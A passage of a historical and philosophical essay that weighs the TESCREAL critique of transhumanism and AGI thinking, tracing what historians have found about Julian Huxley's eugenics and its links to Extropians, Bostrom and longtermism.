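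Some transhumanist writers address Huxley directly and concede most of the history. Niman (2012), in *Transhumanism and Eugenics*, replied to a writer who claimed that Huxley coined "transhumanism" to discuss eugenics without using a word that the Nazis had tarnished. Niman accepted the basic facts as roughly correct for the sake of argument. The claim about why Huxley coined the word is weak, because he kept using the word "eugenics" openly.

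*The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura*, published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, acknowledges that Huxley was a eugenicist. It defends his motives, arguing that his support for eugenics was not meant to reinforce racial prejudice. This is fair to Huxley as he wrote in *We Europeans*, but too kind given the racist views he published in *The Spectator* in 1924.

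*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the critics' own method against them. It traces the charge that the TESCREAL movements are a kind of end-times religion back to early and mid-twentieth-century theological and political arguments, and argues that this tradition has influenced many people on the left without their noticing. Even if that is right, the critique's origins don't make Gebru and Torres wrong, just as Huxley's presidency doesn't make transhumanists wrong.

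Origins do matter when an old assumption has survived unchecked. Galton is again an example. According to the London Review of Books, he made a "beauty map" of the British Isles using a pair of cards hidden in his pockets, one of them for tallying the women he found unattractive. Even if he counted correctly, he treated his own taste as a fact about the women. Readers who know how he made the map know where to look for this mistake, which they might miss if they saw only the finished map.

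Gebru and Torres can say that they use history in this way. Their claim that old attitudes persist among people building AGI is about the present, and evidence can support or refute it. That history is a reason to ask, for example, whether Bostrom's worry about "dysgenic pressures" relies on the old belief that less educated parents pass on worse heredity, but the history cannot show whether it does. The charge of genetic fallacy is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks Huxley's office settles the matter, but a poor reply to Torres's examples from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which critics can judge without knowing anything about Huxley.

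### Whether the seven movements are one

The best-known reply to the acronym itself is Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in 2024. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, Brennan says, may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

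Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are causing deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The peasant would need a name for these shared beliefs, and outsiders to Silicon Valley can use "TESCREALism" in the same way. But the term refers to the premises of a debate, and a person can take part in the debate without accepting all of them.

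Brennan also disputes that the movements are dangerous. Torres relies heavily on thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's claim that torturing one person is better than letting an immense number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant puzzles and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive now and people in the future. Brennan grants that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophical conclusions, and that this is the source of the danger.

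Later in the essay, Brennan quotes Torres's calls to slow or halt technological innovation and points out that many disabled people depend on technology to survive. This may be a good objection to Torres's politics, but it does not help to show that the seven movements are separate. Brennan does not mention Huxley or eugenics, and so does not answer the charge of descent or the evidence about Bostrom.

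Transhumanists themselves also distinguish their movement from others grouped under TESCREAL. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanism Affirmation* lists as misinformation the claim that transhumanism is the same as singularitarianism and longtermism. Vita-More explains that some transhumanists doubt there will be a singularity, and that longtermists give the far future a priority that transhumanists need not accept.

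James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, also replied from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They returned to the acronym's faults in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast that also covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. Hughes had long wanted a different politics for the movement. Bostrom's history describes Hughes's "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone.

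In an early paper, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes himself called much of the movement's politics the product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He surveyed liberal and radical democratic strands, but also one he labeled "neo-Nazi transhumanism". This variety makes it unfair to blame all transhumanists for the views of a few, but it also makes it hard to claim, as Vita-More does, that transhumanism as such opposes everything that defined eugenics.

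In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres replies to the argument from disagreement by saying that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins. Older transhumanist documents support this for much of the bundle. Writing a decade before the acronym became known, More called extropianism a form of transhumanism, named the Russian cosmist Nikolai Fedorov as a precursor, and discussed the singularity as an idea some transhumanists held. He also observed that a "remarkably large number" of transhumanists were preoccupied with avoiding cognitive biases, especially on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, where the rationalist community formed. The FAQ credits Yudkowsky with editorial help and, like longtermists, tells transhumanists that they have a moral duty to reduce existential risks. None of this connects transhumanism with the effective altruists who donate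 to malaria nets, and Brennan's objection is most convincing in their case.

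## What historians have found on the disputed points

Part of this dispute is factual, and historians can check it. Dunér has done the most thorough work. She read Huxley's papers, the early transhumanists' books and magazines, and other scholars' work on the link between them. The scholars she discusses include Bohan, Kevles, Bashford, Weindling, Paul, Comfort and Pilsch, whose findings come up below.

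### From Huxley to Max More

The historian Elise Bohan, who wrote a detailed history of the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s, thinks Huxley had nothing to do with them. She grants that he may have been the first to use "transhumanism" in something like its modern sense, but calls the supposed link between his use and the modern movement an "error". Dunér notes that Bohan based this conclusion on remarks by More and Vita-More. Her conclusion therefore adds little to their own denials. Checking what the founders had read is a better test.

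In 1965 the American science writer D. S. Halacy published *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman*, about people who would upgrade their bodies with implants and machines. He proposed Huxley's concept of the transhuman as a name for "a superior being aware of his potential". In 1972 Robert Ettinger, who founded cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), used "transhumanity" in *Man into Superman* for the next level of human development. He gave no source for the word and later said he could not remember where he had first come across it.

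The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, started using "transhuman" in the late 1960s and did much to popularise it. He said only that he must have hit upon it while teaching. Dunér found Halacy's book on the reading lists among his teaching papers, along with *Toward a Psychology of Being* by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who wrote in its 1968 preface of a coming "transhuman" psychology. The year before, Maslow had told a colleague in a letter that Huxley had already suggested the word "trans-humanistic" and that he found it useful. FM-2030 therefore had at least two books to hand whose authors had got the word from Huxley, so he probably got it from Huxley indirectly, though he never said so.

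The evidence for More is more direct. In 1990 he published his founding essay on transhumanism in *Extropy*, the magazine he had co-founded, with a list of recommended books. The list included Ettinger's book and *Prolongevity II*, in which the science journalist Albert Rosenfeld imagined a future era inhabited, perhaps, by "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". The next year More printed a glossary of futuristic words in which he credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to himself. Dunér points out that Huxley had coined "transhumanism", not "transhuman". When *Extropy* printed a new list of definitions in 1993, it gave "transhuman" a more biological meaning and no longer mentioned Huxley.

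The glossary shows that More connected Huxley with the transhuman within about a year of his founding essay. It does not refute More's claim that the movement coined "transhumanism" independently, because he may have known the word "transhuman" but not "transhumanism", and Dunér accepts that he could have invented the term afresh. She suggests that Huxley's name may have disappeared because crediting him with a biological definition would have linked the movement uncomfortably closely to eugenics, or because More did not realise how concretely Huxley had written about changing human biology. Nothing she cites from the magazine shows which explanation is correct.

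Huxley passed on an idea about evolution as well as the word "transhumanism". FM-2030 read Alvin Toffler's best-seller *Future Shock* (1970) and the physicist Gerald Feinberg's *The Prometheus Project* (1969), which both cite Huxley's collection *New Bottles for New Wine*. Toffler took from Huxley the claim that human evolution was speeding up, and Feinberg took the idea that evolutionary progress might continue in human culture. Dunér finds much the same story in FM-2030, More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, including Huxley's favourite comparison of humanity to a child about to grow up and take charge of itself.

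She also rejects the rhetorician Nasser Zakariya's view that the "trans-" in Huxley's "transhumanism" did not point towards a posthuman stage. Huxley wrote in the 1920s that human nature might change as much as the reptile's did when it became a mammal. Late in life he named "the eugenic transformation of man's genetic nature" as the final aim.

Dunér concludes that Huxley was neither the sole founder of modern transhumanism nor irrelevant to it. She thinks the movement would probably have arisen even if he had never coined the word, since wider cultural and technological trends were leading toward it. This seems about right, although her case for his influence is stronger for some of his ideas than for others. The documents show that his vocabulary and his story of self-directed evolution reached the founders, but they do not show that his plans for eugenics did.

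A few futurists outside the founding group took up both Huxley and eugenics. In *The Moral Society* (1971), John David Garcia quoted Huxley on evolution becoming conscious of itself and discussed genetic engineering as a new "eugenic possibility".

Some transhumanists now gladly claim Huxley as an ancestor. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's biographical page *Julian Huxley* calls him "one of the intellectual founders" of its tradition. The page shows how transhumanists see their ancestry today, but it isn't evidence of what anyone read in 1990.

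### Eugenics after 1945

Historians disagree about how far eugenics survived the Nazi regime, which affects whether modern transhumanists could have inherited it from a continuing movement or only from old books. Daniel Kevles holds that the Nazi horrors largely discredited it as a social programme. Alison Bashford and Philippa Levine reply that people did not abandon it suddenly, and that moderate, non-racist versions continued in some places. Paul Weindling, a historian of medicine, stresses its continuity in Britain and treats Huxley as a crucial bridge between the older eugenics and a new kind based on molecular biology.

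These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a programme can lose public support while scientists go on believing in it. Diane Paul, for example, found that agreement on eugenics began to collapse in the mid-1940s, but also that most pioneers of human genetics were active eugenicists.

In the 1960s Huxley was still recommending artificial insemination with the deep-frozen sperm of "outstanding male donors", and other scientists attacked him for it. Geneticists had found far more inherited variation in natural populations than they expected, and because this variation seemed useful, a human breeding programme became harder to defend. In 1959 the biologist Peter Medawar urged eugenicists to rethink their position: "Twenty years ago it all seemed easy." In 1964 Alfred Mirsky, reviewing Huxley's essays in *Scientific American*, accused him of ignoring the risk of changing the species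 irreversibly.

The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky joined in the next year, writing that no serious scientist would advocate a programme of genetic improvement before more was known about human heredity. Donohue's *The Bare Replacement*, an archival study of geneticists and bioethicists after the war, nevertheless counts him among the supporters of eugenics and even of involuntary sterilisation, partly because he wrote an admiring preface to Frederick Osborn's post-war defence of eugenics. If this is correct, Dobzhansky may have objected more to Huxley's haste than to his aim of genetic improvement.

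Donohue goes further than the other historians and argues that post-war genetics strengthened eugenics, because its supporters thought they finally had a proper science behind them. There were dissenters, including the geneticist I. M. Lerner, who pointed out that everyone carries several harmful mutations on average, so stopping all carriers from having children would end the human race. Donohue thinks few of Lerner's colleagues listened. Most of this evidence is American, and it concerns what scientists advocated. State officials in the United States also went on sterilising people without consent, and the geneticists apparently took no notice.

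Gebru and Torres date the decline of first-wave eugenics to the 1970s and the start of the second wave to the 1990s, but the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer was already calling genetic engineering a "new eugenics" in the late 1960s, while Huxley was alive and publishing. Prenatal testing spread soon afterwards. Kevles counts about 5,000 prenatal diagnoses of genetic disorders in the United States in all the years before 1976, after which the number rose quickly to at least 20,000 a year. The critics are therefore right about continuity, and the gap between their two waves may be smaller than they suppose. But the continuity was largely in the work of genetics departments and hospitals, years before More founded *Extropy*.

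Nathaniel Comfort, a historian of science, argues that eugenics lasted because doctors found it increasingly hard to separate curing a disease from preventing it, or preventing it from improving the patient. He sees a "eugenic impulse" behind all three, the wish to relieve suffering and to perfect human beings. He does not think the impulse is evil in itself, because what people do with it depends on the science and politics of their time and country. For example, a wish to spare children an inherited disease might lead to forced sterilisation under one government and to a voluntary blood test under another.

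Dunér prefers this term to "eugenics" for what connects Huxley with today's transhumanists. It explains the continuity, but it is broad. She notes that many people who would never call themselves transhumanists share the impulse, since demand for genetic testing and high-tech medicine keeps growing. If expectant parents who ask for a test have it too, it does not set transhumanists apart. Gebru and Torres need something narrower, such as a belief that some groups of people have worse heredity than others.

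### The place of the individual

Bashford compared Huxley's transhumanism with the modern kind and found one real difference, the place of the individual. Huxley wanted to improve the species, while later transhumanists moved to a liberal or even neoliberal position in which individuals improve themselves. Andrew Pilsch, a scholar of English, by contrast thinks Huxley's 1957 essay first made the individual the central unit of transhuman evolution, and he holds Huxley partly responsible for the "ego-driven" transhumanism of later decades. Dunér remarks that Pilsch did little to support these claims.

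Huxley's other writings give them some support, though. After the war he wrote that people who developed themselves were acting virtuously and need not feel selfish. He wanted a "Fulfillment Society" to replace the welfare state. In 1962 he said that eugenic improvement could be achieved by consent, through persuasion, education and good leadership, rather than by the methods of stock breeding. His friend H. J. Muller defended him by describing a modern eugenics that made room for free choice.

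Huxley wrote in 1942 that eugenics might one day develop "true castes" of people with altruistic and communal impulses. Even in the 1960s he wanted to discourage people he considered genetically inferior from having children. He valued well-developed individuals partly for what they would add to the common pool of inherited traits. Dunér agrees with Bashford on this point, and says Huxley certainly did not believe that everyone should have the right to choose as they please. Huxley came to favour voluntary methods, but he still wanted to use them to improve the species.

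Huxley's own disclaimers should be given little weight. As early as 1926 he called it a travesty to associate eugenics with state control and "eugenic policemen", but in the same decade he favoured segregating and sterilising people called feebleminded.

Max More broke with this outlook when he argued for "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's body through surgery, genetic engineering or other technology. Huxley never considered such a right. But not everyone close to transhumanism focuses on the individual. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology suits small, close-knit societies and cannot cope with nuclear weapons or environmental disaster, so citizens need biomedical enhancement of their moral dispositions. Dunér calls this argument virtually identical to Huxley's. Anyone who accepts it has a strong reason not to leave enhancement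 to personal choice, because the people who most need better morals might well decline.

Parental choice is not new either. The eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested in 1935 that parents who chose a sperm donor on eugenic grounds would feel a deeper bond with the child, who would embody their ideals. Bostrom speculated in 2003 that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. The rule that genetic advice should serve the client and not the population became normal among genetic counsellors during the 1950s, long before a transhumanist movement existed to demand it.

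Paul explains that such history seldom comes up because both friends and enemies of enhancement describe eugenics as brutal state control. Enemies can then condemn enhancement by calling it eugenics, and friends can say that voluntary enhancement is not eugenics at all. According to an essay excerpted by Bunk, European eugenicists often preferred genetic counselling to sterilisation, or gave money to couples they thought genetically well endowed so that they could have families. Its author uses this to warn readers against equating Huxley's ideas with Nazi Germany. The warning is fair, but if much of eugenics was mild and voluntary, transhumanists cannot show that their own programme is different merely by showing that it is mild and voluntary too.

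Dunér makes a similar complaint about critics. To call a practice eugenics today is to denounce it, she writes, and many critics draw the parallel essentially to end the conversation. She also thinks that accusing transhumanists of being heirs to eugenics can hide how many other people share the same wishes. Yet she concludes that contemporary transhumanism is undeniably tied to "aspects of eugenic thought". That limited wording fits the evidence, which supports a shared hope of directing human evolution and raising human abilities much better than it supports a shared view of race, which Huxley's later eugenics did not rest on.

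### AGI and the far future

This conclusion is about transhumanism. Dunér mostly leaves artificial intelligence and space colonisation out of her study and reports little about Huxley and machines.

In 1933 Huxley saw an early computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was enormously impressed, describing it as a machine for multiplying the power of brains. Some thirty years later he attended a symposium on the human future where the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed bypassing speech and hearing, so that people could "plug in to each other intellectually" through machines. The resulting "multiple brain" would speed up invention. Huxley told Price that he was very interested in concrete proposals like this one. Dunér dates the exchange to 1963, when the discussion appeared in print, while Seen & Unseen places the meeting in London in 1962. The exchange is weak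 evidence because Huxley was responding politely to Price's idea, and the minds in Price's machine were human.

Other people adapted Huxley's work to computers. In 1972 the computer scientist John Kemeny drew on a discussion of symbiosis, the close partnership of two species, in *The Science of Life* to argue that humans and computers now lived in symbiosis and would affect each other's evolution. Garcia expected the boundary between people and machines to blur, and humanity eventually to live "beyond the stars". This is the closest thing on record to a line of influence from Huxley's books to AI. Dunér finds it somewhat surprising, because Huxley himself never wrote about human-machine beings.

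She regards the later interest in AI as a departure from Huxley. He thought that conceptual thought made humans unique, whereas many later transhumanists expected robots and computers to be intelligent too, and could imagine a posthuman future with nothing organic in it. Another source for these ideas was the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote in 1962 that "the tool we have invented is our successor". This is much closer to what Gebru and Torres find in the AGI movement than anything Huxley is known to have written. From 1975 the L5 group, formed in Arizona, attracted futurists from around the country, including the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the futurist Hans Moravec, and many of the people around it later joined More's Extropy Institute. Historians can trace AI's entry into transhumanism through these people without mentioning Huxley.

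There is a little more evidence linking Huxley to longtermism. In the 1957 essay, he included the welfare of future generations among people's duties. If natural selection could produce man in a couple of thousand million years, he asked in 1962, what might conscious effort achieve in the "thousands of millions to which he can reasonably look forward"? *Science of the Future*, a chapter in the book *With and Without Galton*, opens with that sentence. Huxley also feared that humanity would not survive that long. In 1969 he and a co-author warned of a "Frankenstein tendency" to lose control of inventions, which sounds much like later writing on existential risk.

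Huxley did not, however, reach the longtermists' conclusion. The argument Torres attacks depends on how many people could exist, whereas Huxley looked forward to what the species might become and wanted population growth checked. The idea that a future is better for containing as many minds as possible would probably have dismayed him.

Historians can use documents to trace Huxley's word "transhumanism" and his story of evolution as far as the circle around *Extropy* in the early 1990s. Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 and quoted the 1957 essay in 2005, so at least one founder of longtermism had read Huxley. Dunér reports no letter, citation or reading list showing that Huxley influenced longtermist ethics or anyone's decision to build AGI. Critics who argue for such influence have to rely on what is known about Bostrom, Goertzel and the Extropians.
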